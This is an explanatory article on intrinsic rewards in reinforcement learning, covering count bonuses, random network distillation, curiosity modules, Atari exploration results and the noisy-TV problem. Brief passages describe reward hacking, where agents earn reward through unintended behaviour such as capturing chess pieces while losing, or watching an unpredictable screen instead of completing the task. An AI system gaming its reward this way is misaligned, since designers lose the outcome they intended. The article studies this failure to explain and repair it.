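# How intrinsic reward shapes which behaviours and skills a reinforcement learning agent acquires

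## Basic concepts of reward and learned behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a single number the agent receives after each action. Designers usually tie the reward to an outcome they want, such as winning a game, but they can also reward the agent for entering a place it has seldom visited or encountering something it failed to predict. The agent then learns to do more of whatever is rewarded. Rewards that depend on the agent's own experience rather than on success at a task are called intrinsic rewards. They influence what an agent explores while it learns and what it can do afterwards.

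### States, actions and policies

The standard description of the learning loop comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state. A state might be a position in a maze or a list of sensor readings. Actions can be as low-level as setting the voltages for a robot's motors or as high-level as choosing where to drive.

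The agent chooses actions according to its policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The framework also assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Intrinsic rewards make this assumption harder to satisfy, for reasons explained below.

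### Return and discount

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹, so with γ = 0.9 a reward on the next step counts in full and a reward of 1 on the fourth step counts as 0.9³, or 0.729. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. For example, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

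The discount factor γ affects what an agent learns to do, even when the rewards stay the same. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a corridor of three squares between two exits, only one of which gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward, so only the square beside the rewarded exit has an action with any value. With γ = 1, every action in every square has a value of 1, because the agent can always reach the rewarded exit later, so the values don't indicate which way to go. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route to the reward has the highest value. Sutton and Barto pose a related problem in which a robot receives 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and never gets better at escaping. Escaping after ten steps gives the same return as escaping after ten thousand. A discount would fix this, as would the more usual reward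 of −1 for every step spent in the maze.

### How an update makes rewarded actions more likely

Policy gradient methods show most plainly how reward turns into behaviour. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the agent plays through an episode with its current policy while the program records each state, action and reward. For each action, the program then adds up the discounted rewards that followed. It calculates which small change to the network's parameters θ would make that action more likely in that state, and it makes the change in proportion to the return:

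θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ln π(a|s)

Here η is a small step size and ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the action's probability. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a negative return reverses the direction of the update, making the action less likely.

For example, suppose a policy goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. It stores one adjustable score per action and converts the scores into probabilities with the standard softmax function. If the agent goes left and the return is 1, a single update with learning rate η = 0.2 raises the probability of left to about 0.55. A return of −1 would lower it to about 0.45, and a return of 0 would leave it unchanged.

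Many methods replace the raw return with the advantage, the amount by which an action does better than the policy's average from the same state. Others estimate each action's return and pick the action with the highest estimate. In all of them, the update depends only on the number, not on what it represents. An action that happened to precede a reward is strengthened as much as the action that caused it, and only repetition over many episodes separates the two. REINFORCE also learns only from actions the agent has tried. By strengthening some behaviour, reward therefore also determines what experience the agent will collect next.

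### Sparse reward

REINFORCE learns nothing from a return of zero, and in many tasks almost every return is zero. Murphy defines a sparse reward as one that is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it happens to reach the goal. The usual example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes as a benchmark for the problem. The player moves between rooms, picks up keys and torches, and scores only by finding an object or reaching a room's exit.

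Simple agents explore by adding randomness to their choice of actions. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but takes a random action with a small probability ε. This works well when rewards are frequent. It fails when they are sparse, because consecutive random moves undo one another and the agent stays near its starting point. Aubret and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of consistency over time. If a key lies at the end of 20 moves, and only one of four directions is right at each move, purely random play finds the sequence about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Reaching a place on open ground is easier because many routes lead there, but a random walker's typical distance from its start grows only with the square root of the number of moves, so getting 100 squares away takes on the order of 10,000 moves.

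One remedy is for the designer to add rewards for progress, but this takes knowledge the designer may not have. For example, a reward for getting closer to the exit of a maze requires the length of the shortest path, which the designer can compute only by solving the maze. Extra rewards also invite reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

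### Intrinsic reward

Intrinsic reward is a different remedy. A program computes it from the agent's own experience or models, for example from how often the agent has visited a state or how badly it predicted what came next. The most common way to use it is to add it to the task reward, the reward for the outcome the designer wants (also called extrinsic reward):

r_total = r_task + β·r_int

The bonus coefficient β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward relative to the task reward. Aubret and colleagues put a weight on each term of the sum, but one weight is enough, since multiplying both terms by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. Adding an intrinsic reward does not require a new learning rule. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), for example, uses an ordinary policy gradient in its experiments to increase the sum of the two rewards.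 If β is zero, the agent learns from the task reward alone, and if the designer removes r_task, it learns from the intrinsic reward alone. Some added rewards provably leave the best policy for the task unchanged, but most intrinsic rewards have no such guarantee.

The idea of intrinsic reward came from psychology. In the 1950s psychologists tried to explain why animals and people explore without food or another prize at stake, at first by positing drives to explore and manipulate. Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1960 that they look for a balance between the novel and the familiar. The idea reached machine learning around 1990, through Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity and Sutton's Dyna-Q+, an agent that received a bonus for states it had not visited for a long time. In the 2000s Barto, Satinder Singh and others recast intrinsic motivation as a kind of reward within reinforcement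 learning. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is still vague. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis start from the everyday sense of doing something "for its own sake" and end with a continuum with no sharp dividing line. Singh, Lewis and colleagues call the question "murky and controversial" in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In practice, it helps to ask whether the same reward formula could be used for a different task without being rewritten, as a count of visits could but a chess score could not. Where the reward is calculated doesn't matter, because in the formal framework all reward comes from outside the agent, which cannot change the calculation at will.

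### A target that moves

A task reward usually stays fixed while the agent learns, but most intrinsic rewards change. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) gives a typical example, a bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. This bonus falls from β at N = 1 to β/2 at N = 4 and β/10 at N = 100. Bonuses that depend on a learned model also change, because the model improves with training. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), intrinsic rewards commonly shrink when the agent returns to a state, though the bonus in Dyna-Q+ grew with the time since the agent's last visit.

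The usual proofs that learning converges assume a fixed reward for each state and action. A count bonus breaks this assumption when the agent observes its position but not its visit counts. The same position earns a large bonus early in training and almost none later, and nothing the agent observes explains the change. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compare this to a reward that differs between odd and even time steps, where a policy that can't distinguish the two can't be optimal. They therefore gave the policy the visit counts, or a compressed version of them, as an extra input, and report better exploration with several kinds of bonus. The drawback is that the agent has a larger set of states to learn about.

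The drift is partly useful, because a bonus that fades stops drawing the agent to places it already knows and eventually lets the task reward dominate. But the drift also means that an agent trained on intrinsic reward alone does not settle into a fixed behaviour, so what it does depends partly on when training stops.

### A screen and a goal

In a small example, an agent stands in a corridor next to a screen. If it walks away, it reaches a goal on its fourth step, receives a task reward of 1, and the episode ends. If it stays, the screen shows pictures that the agent cannot predict, and the agent receives an intrinsic reward of 1, scaled down by β, for each step it watches. (Rewards for prediction error do attract real agents to unpredictable screens.) The discount factor is 0.9.

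Walking to the goal has a discounted value of 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. With β = 0.1, the screen gives a reward of 0.1 per step, so staying there forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0 and is the best policy. With β = 0.05, staying is worth only 0.5, and the best policy is to leave immediately for the goal. The two policies are equally good at β = 0.0729. The corridor, network and learning rule are the same in both cases, but with the larger β the agent learns a behaviour that never completes the task.

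The agent's choice also depends on the discount factor and on whether the screen's reward fades. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is worth 0.970 and even a screen that gives 0.05 per step is worth 5, so the agent stays at the screen. If the screen's reward fades as 0.1/√N, an agent that could foresee the decline would watch for one step and then go to the goal. An agent that cannot see N may keep watching for longer, because its estimate of the screen's value is based on earlier, higher rewards.

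These figures are for the best policy, which the agent may not learn. An agent that has never walked four steps in the right direction has no evidence that the goal exists, so it may learn to stay at the screen even when the screen is worth only 0.5.

### Other influences, and how to measure behaviour

What an agent learns depends on its architecture, inputs, body and environment as well as its reward. Architecture means the form and size of the agent's networks, including any memory or hierarchy. An agent without memory cannot tell whether it has already searched a room, whatever bonus it earns for searching. Aubret and colleagues point out that an agent learns to navigate more easily from coordinates than from first-person images. A robot without a gripper cannot learn to grasp under any reward, and the agent in the corridor would have gone straight to the goal if there had been no screen.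 *Finite Markov Decision Processes* formally counts motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, but in experiments it is useful to vary the body and the rest of the environment separately. To attribute a behaviour to the reward, an experimenter has to change the reward and keep the other factors fixed.

To compare behaviours, researchers most commonly measure return, often as a game score. They need to report task return separately from total return, because the agent at the screen, at β = 0.1, has the highest total return available but a task return of zero. They also need to report the amount of training with any score. In the tables of the 2023 survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, the best result on *Montezuma's Revenge* with intrinsic motivation is 16,800 points after 3.5 billion steps, while a method that imitates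 demonstrations scores 58,175 points after 200,000 steps.

Coverage, the share of an environment's states or positions that the agent visits, measures exploration directly and needs no task. It doesn't show how the agent divides its time, so an agent that visits every room once briefly and spends the rest of its time in a corner still has full coverage. Maps of where the agent spends its time reveal this. Success on later tasks is the most demanding measure because it shows whether the agent gained anything useful from exploring. Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured exploration itself in mazes that contain no goal, and used separate tasks to test whether the exploration helped.

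All of these measures are noisy. Two runs of the same agent can produce very different results, and Murphy warns that this variance often makes it hard to draw valid conclusions. He relays a recommendation to report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results, with an estimate of its uncertainty. If two intrinsic rewards are compared using only one run of each, any difference between them could easily be due to chance.

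## Rewards for novelty

The simplest novelty reward is the count bonus β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state and β is a constant. The uncertainty of an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent knows least about what its actions do. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues trace the bonus to a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman. That algorithm adds β/√N to each action's estimated reward and has a proven bound on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. A bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N has no such guarantee, because the agent stops exploring too early.

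The bonus counts toward the return like any other reward, so it draws an agent to the edge of what it has seen. Suppose β is 1 and an agent is in a room where it has visited every square 100 times, so each step earns about 0.1. With γ = 0.9, wandering there forever gives a return of about 1.0. If one unvisited square lies beyond five familiar ones, walking to it and then wandering on gives about 1.53. If the unvisited area is large enough to offer a new square at every later step, the return is about 6.3. As the agent visits the new squares, their bonuses fall and the most valuable destination moves further out.

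This calculation assumes the agent already knows that the unvisited squares are valuable. In practice, many agents receive the bonus only after they arrive, so their experience gives them no reason to head for a place they have never reached. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adds the bonus to the agent's value estimates instead of its rewards. The paper tests this method in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent reaches the goal only by going right at every step. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ on a grid of size N, or about once in a million episodes for N = 20. The agent with value bonuses covered the whole state space, even on the larger grids.

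### Counting images

Exact counts are useless when the state is an image, because the agent almost never sees the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts, which come from a density model. This is a program that assigns a probability to each image based on the images it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ sightings of this image out of n̂ in total, then ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving the two equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

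N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if seeing an image once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. A smaller change in the model implies that the image was already more familiar.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent switched between waiting and walking upwards every 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the true count, even though the cars were in different places each time. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between two states' values did not match the true ratio, so pseudo-counts are better for ranking states by familiarity than for counting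 visits.

In the exploration experiments, the bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the image's pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for a new image and about 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. With the bonus, the agent learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

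The method requires a density model that never assigns an image a lower probability after learning from it, because a drop would make the pseudo-count negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaces the original simple model with a neural network called PixelCNN, and adds that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time.

### Random network distillation

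Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided density models altogether. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The first, the target, has random parameters that never change. It converts each observation x into a list of numbers f(x), which mean nothing but are always the same for the same x. The second network, the predictor, trains on the observations the agent collects and learns to reproduce the target's output. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's squared error:

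r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The prediction error is small for observations that resemble the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of the digit increased.

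A predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every input, and the reward would then disappear even for new places. Burda and colleagues argue from the digit experiment that ordinary training does not generalise that far. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) nevertheless lists two serious drawbacks of RND, the fading of the signal and sensitivity to how the designer initialises the random target. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution.

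RND also avoids one problem with predicting the future, which is that an agent cannot predict a coin toss however often it watches one. RND only has to reproduce features of the image already on the screen, and both faces of the coin soon become familiar. A screen that keeps showing new pictures is harder to handle, because RND can still give persistently high novelty to random observations (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*).

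Burda and colleagues also let the intrinsic return continue after the game ends. If it stopped there, an agent that died would lose all future novelty rewards, so it might avoid risky jumps that lead somewhere new. In tests on *Montezuma's Revenge* without any task reward, agents found more rooms when the return continued, and one run found 21. Four of the five runs in the best setting reached a score of 6,700 at some point, because picking up keys and opening doors earns points and also leads to new rooms. They did not keep scoring that highly, since the agent had no reason to repeat these actions once they were familiar.

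With the game score added, RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. One run with longer training visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. The benefit varied between games. On *Venture*, RND scored 1,859, compared with 0 without the bonus. On *Private Eye*, it scored 8,666, compared with 105 without the bonus and a human average of 69,571. It made little difference on *Solaris*, and on *Pitfall!* neither agent found any positive reward.

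### Rewards for even coverage

State-entropy rewards encourage the agent to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the states it can reach. The entropy of its visits is highest when it visits every state equally often. Measuring entropy directly would again require a density model, so researchers estimate it from distances. If the nearest stored neighbours of a state are far away, the agent has rarely been in that region. RE3, the method that Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021) present in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, uses the reward

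r_int = log(1 + ‖y − y_k‖)

where y is a list of features computed from the observation and y_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored observations. A distance of 0 earns nothing, a distance of 1 earns 0.69 and a distance of 9 earns 2.30. An agent therefore earns more for a state that differs greatly from its past experience than for one that is new but similar. A plain count would treat both as first visits.

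APT, introduced in Liu and Abbeel's *Behavior From the Void* (2021), averages over several neighbours and learns its features by contrastive training. This teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. RE3 instead takes its features from a random network that is never trained. On simulated walking and running tasks, Seo and colleagues found that random features worked better than contrastive ones and better than features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. They attribute this to a more stable reward, since the distance between two given states never changes.

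Liu and Abbeel also tested whether this kind of exploration helps agents learn tasks later. They trained agents for 5 million steps without a task reward and then introduced one. Agents trained with APT learned the new tasks better than agents starting from scratch, while agents trained with a count bonus on raw pixels did not. Liu and Abbeel suspect the density model did not work well on raw pixels.

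### Bonuses that reset each episode

A novelty bonus based on an agent's whole history does little to encourage exploration when every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated maze, because almost every observation is new whether the agent explores the maze or stays near the entrance. Episodic bonuses instead compare the current state only with earlier states from the same episode.

In *Never Give Up* (2020), the agent starts each episode with an empty memory. At every step it converts the observation into features of what it can control, compares them with the features in memory, and then stores them. The less they resemble the stored features, the larger the reward. The agent learns to visit as many different states as it can within one episode, including states it has visited in thousands of earlier episodes. The reward also includes a factor for novelty over the agent's lifetime.

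*RIDE* (2020) rewards actions that change the agent's surroundings:

r_int = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′)

Here φ gives learned features of the states before and after the action, and N_ep counts visits to a state during the episode. Walking into a wall changes nothing, so it earns no reward. Opening a door earns a reward, but the reward shrinks each time the agent opens and closes it again.

NovelD rewards the agent for moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. Its reward is the increase in RND error from one state to the next, or zero if the error falls, so the agent gains nothing from moving around inside an area that is equally new throughout. The agent can earn the reward only on its first visit to a state in each episode. *BeBold* (2020), an earlier version of the method, tested its parts separately in grid worlds. RND with the first-visit rule solved a task with seven rooms, but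 only the full method solved one with twelve. The published scores don't establish which of these bonuses is best, because the papers also use different learning algorithms. Later tests that use the same algorithm for every bonus are a better guide.

Resetting the bonus can also cause problems. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), which trains agents to explore software, argues that a state should never count as new twice, because otherwise the agent can collect rewards by cycling through a few screens. Unlike a generated maze, a software application stays the same between episodes. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), episodic methods also tend to give high rewards to random or uninformative states early in training, when an agent's memory holds little. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), adding an episodic count bonus did not consistently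 help agents learning a series of tasks. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) also points out that NovelD is not guaranteed to leave the best policy for the task unchanged.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues' RND agent often changed its behaviour once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They tentatively suggest that the agent rarely experiences these dangerous situations because they are hard to get into, so the predictor's error stays high. Letting the intrinsic return continue after death probably adds to the effect, since an agent that dies then loses only the time it takes to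 get back.

The same agent also failed to plan ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To get through the last two doors, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed, even though opening them would immediately earn points. The novelty of the final room is too far off to outweigh those points, and Burda and colleagues report that the agent rarely found this strategy. They conclude that RND handles local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions coordinated over a long period.

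### Losing the frontier

A bonus that fades with each visit can also leave places half explored. For example, an agent might start in a room between two mazes, explore part of the left one, then happen to go right and spend a long time exploring all of the right one. The remaining bonuses are then deep in the left maze, because the agent has already used up those near its entrance, and the network may have forgotten how to reach them. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this detachment. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to a distant intrinsic reward combined with a network that forgets.

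Even an agent that remembers the route may not complete it, because it explores by adding random actions. If a route needs 100 exact moves and the agent gets each move wrong 5% of the time, it succeeds in only about 0.6% of attempts. Go-Explore addresses both problems by keeping an archive of the states it has reached. It picks one, returns to it without taking random actions, and then explores from there.

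An agent still can't tell from its archive alone where the unvisited regions are. Carlson (2026) points out in *TopoExplore* that counts and prediction errors describe single states, so the entrance to a sealed room earns no more reward than any stretch of wall. His method adds a bonus for archived states that border an enclosed, unvisited region. It found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, compared with 152 for Go-Explore alone. It did not improve the score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where such regions are rare.

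### What counts as different

Every novelty reward depends on which states are treated as the same. If the screen shows a running clock and the agent counts exact images, every frame is new, so standing still earns as much as exploring. If the agent counts only positions, bringing a key back to a room it has already visited earns nothing extra, although the key may open a door there. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves that a count bonus can lead an agent to prefer a constantly changing display to an inspection that would teach it something.

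A common solution is to train the features to predict which action the agent took between two observations. The features then tend to capture things the agent's actions affect, such as its position, rather than passing traffic. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained features this way for an agent called Wayfarer and found that they improved its performance. They used separate features for the network that chooses actions, since a countdown may matter for the task even if the agent should not be rewarded for its novelty.

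Novelty has an unusually clear definition in software. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* gives the agent a reward of 1 when its action runs code that no earlier action has run, and 0 otherwise. Two screens that look different but use the same code count as the same. Novelty bonuses for language models are harder to design because text has no such ready-made measure.

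### Hard-exploration games in 2026

By 2026, programs could score far above the human average on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The best results came from restoring promising game states rather than training an agent with a novelty reward to find its way back to them. Mhammedi and Cohan's method, GowU, runs many copies of a game with mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the surviving copy with the highest score, using RND's error to break ties. Exploration failed without this novelty estimate. A second phase trains a policy on the best sequences.

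The table shows average scores collected by Mhammedi and Cohan, with human averages from Burda and colleagues. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight are later agents that also train on intrinsic rewards.

| Method | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Venture* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 1,188 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (approximate) | 14,517 | 16,211 | 2,328 |
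| Go-Explore, without game-specific knowledge | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| GowU, after the second phase | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

The last two methods have an advantage in this comparison because they can return to saved states during exploration. GowU also ran without the *Pitfall!* timer during exploration, but not when training or testing the final policy.

Agents that must play each game from the beginning still struggle. Lintunen and Machado tested agents on ten difficult Atari games for 200 million frames each. Wayfarer, which learns its own multi-step skills and plays a single copy of the game, did better than the other agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, but humans did at least as well on both. On *Pitfall!*, no agent scored above zero.

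## Rewards for prediction error

A prediction-error reward, which researchers often call curiosity, depends on how badly the agent predicted the result of its last action, whereas a novelty reward depends on how familiar a state is. A familiar state can therefore still produce a prediction-error reward if the agent can't yet predict what will happen there.

Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first version of a prediction-error reward to 1990. A neural network served as a world model, predicting what the agent would observe after an action, and the reward was proportional to the network's errors. The agent learns to bring about events that the model gets wrong, and the model trains on those events. Once the model predicts them correctly, they no longer bring a reward, and the agent has to look elsewhere. The title of Schmidhuber's 1991 paper, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom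 in model-building neural controllers*, names both halves of this cycle.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on events that no model can predict, because the reward for them never runs out. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) therefore presents an agent that looks for situations in which it expects to learn something. Researchers returned to the simpler error reward in 2017 because measuring how much a large network was learning still took too much computation.

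### The intrinsic curiosity module

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wanted a curiosity reward for agents that see only images. Predicting every pixel is hard and often pointless. An agent watching leaves in a breeze will never learn to predict how each leaf will move, so a reward for prediction error would keep it watching something that doesn't affect it. They wanted to predict only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

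Their method, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), has three parts. An encoder φ turns each observation, a stack of four small greyscale frames, into 288 numbers. The inverse model takes these features from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took:

â = g(φ(s), φ(s′))

The forward model f predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. Its squared error, with a scaling factor η, is the reward:

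r_int = (η/2) · ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

The inverse model shapes the features, as it later did in Wayfarer, so that they leave out things like moving leaves, which don't help identify the agent's action. It also prevents a useless solution. If the encoder were trained only to make its features easy for the forward model to predict, it could turn every image into the same 288 numbers, and the error would be zero everywhere.

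Pathak and colleagues tested ICM on a nine-room map from the game *Doom*, with a task reward of 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, ICM found it in every run, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, ICM found the vest in 66% of runs, and a version that predicted pixels never found it. The plots are based on only three runs per method. Replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers did not help any agent reach the goal, so the benefit did not come simply from having an extra reward.

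The agents also learned without any task reward. In *Doom* they walked along corridors and through rooms instead of bumping into walls. In *Super Mario Bros.* they crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because an agent that dies early sees only scenes it already predicts well. They got no further than a pit 38% of the way through, which takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

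### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the same kind of reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, two physics simulations and two mazes. The agents received no task reward and no signal that an episode had ended, since that signal can reveal the task. For example, in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough for a high score.

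The study compared four sets of features for the forward model to predict:

- raw pixels
- the output of a random network that never changes
- ICM's features, which come from the inverse model
- features from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them

Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Agents with ICM's features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features in 70%. ICM's features beat random ones in only 55% of the games, and the autoencoder's features did no better than either. On Atari, then, most of the gain came from predicting features instead of pixels, and learning those features with an inverse model added little.

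Burda and colleagues think random features do well because they give the forward model a fixed target, while learned features shift during training. Random features may lose information, and ICM's learned features may leave out important things the agent can't immediately affect, such as the other driver's car. Learned features transferred better: after training on one *Mario* level, agents with either kind of features had a head start on a similar-looking level, but only those with ICM's features had a head start on a level with night-time colours. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) dropped the inverse model. Its world model predicts an older copy of its own features, and the prediction error both trains the model and rewards the agent. It outperformed ICM and RND, the random-network novelty bonus, on ten hard Atari games.

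Agents in the large-scale study learned some elaborate behaviour. With 2,048 copies of *Mario* running in parallel, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. An agent controlling a simulated paddle learned to intercept and strike two balls, and one controlling an ant-like robot with eight joints developed something like a walk. When curious agents controlled both sides of *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the emulator broke and began cycling through background colours.

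### Why surprise can raise a game score

In *Breakout*, every brick the ball removes leaves a more complicated pattern, which the forward model predicts less accurately. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the model already predicts well. An agent rewarded only for prediction error therefore keeps the ball in play, which also earns points. Burda and colleagues suggest that prediction error often leads to high scores in games because designers lay them out to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the scores reflect the design of the games as much as the reward, and they are poor evidence of how the agent would perform in environments that nobody designed for exploring.

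The link between curiosity and game score fails when the score has little to do with exploring, or when the agent explores badly. Burda and colleagues give *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* as games where curious agents can do worse than random play. In *Tetris*, clearing rows raises the score but reduces surprise, because it returns the board to a familiar state. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) found in *SMiRL* that ICM and RND agents built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores fell as training went on.

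An agent can also lose progress when it has nothing new left to predict. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Mario* and ran it on the third without further training, where it covered an average distance of 319. After more curiosity training on the third level, the average dropped to 97.5. The agent could not get past a difficult point and could already predict everything before it, so its reward was close to zero and its policy slowly deteriorated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

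### The noisy-TV problem

A fair coin shows why unpredictable events are a trap. Let heads be 1 and tails 0, and suppose the model predicts a number q. Its average squared error is

½(1 − q)² + ½q² = 0.25 + (q − 0.5)²

The best prediction for a fair coin is q = 0.5, which gives a squared error, and therefore a reward, of 0.25 on every toss, however long the model trains. If the agent instead presses a switch that always turns on a lamp, and the model again starts at q = 0.5, the first press also gives a reward of 0.25. If each press halves the distance between q and 1, the next two presses give 0.0625 and 0.0156, and the total never exceeds one third, which is less than the 0.5 from two coin tosses. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 2.5 if the agent tosses the coin forever.

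Measuring prediction error differently does not stop the agent from being rewarded for random events. Burda and colleagues define the reward as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Even with a perfect model, the agent receives ln 2, or 0.69, for each toss of a fair coin, and 6.9 each time a screen picks at random from 1,000 pictures. The reward is highest for the most random event available, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues add that the error can also stay high without true randomness if the network is too small, the learning algorithm is poor or information is hidden from the agent.

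*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested the trap in a 30-by-30 grid. In one half, each visit to a cell produced 200 fresh coin tosses as the observation, so even the best possible prediction was off by a distance of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. In the other half, the observations were learnable. An agent with Schmidhuber's original error reward started on the boundary. After 35,000 steps, its model had learned almost nothing about the learnable half, where its average error was still 7.11.

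Burda and colleagues put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent received a curiosity reward and a task reward for reaching the far room. The television drastically slowed learning with both random features and ICM features, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The problem had not appeared in the games, so the researchers had to build an environment to demonstrate it.

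The test that suggested ICM was immune used noise that the agent could neither seek out nor control. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the image with white noise, and ICM still got a perfect score while the pixel version struggled. The noise covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went, and the encoder could ignore it because it was unrelated to the agent's actions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes this kind of noise from noise that the agent triggers. When the agent holds the remote control, the inverse model can use a change of picture to infer which button the agent pressed, so training pushes the encoder to represent the screen.

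### Repairs for unpredictable events

One repair is to estimate how random an event is and subtract that from the reward. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, used a network that predicts both the next observation and the variance σ̂² around its prediction:

r_int = (s′ − ŝ′)² − ησ̂²

The reward is averaged over all the numbers in the observation, and η sets how much of the predicted variance is subtracted. For the coin, the squared error is 0.25 and a well-trained network also predicts a variance of 0.25, so the reward is zero when η = 1.

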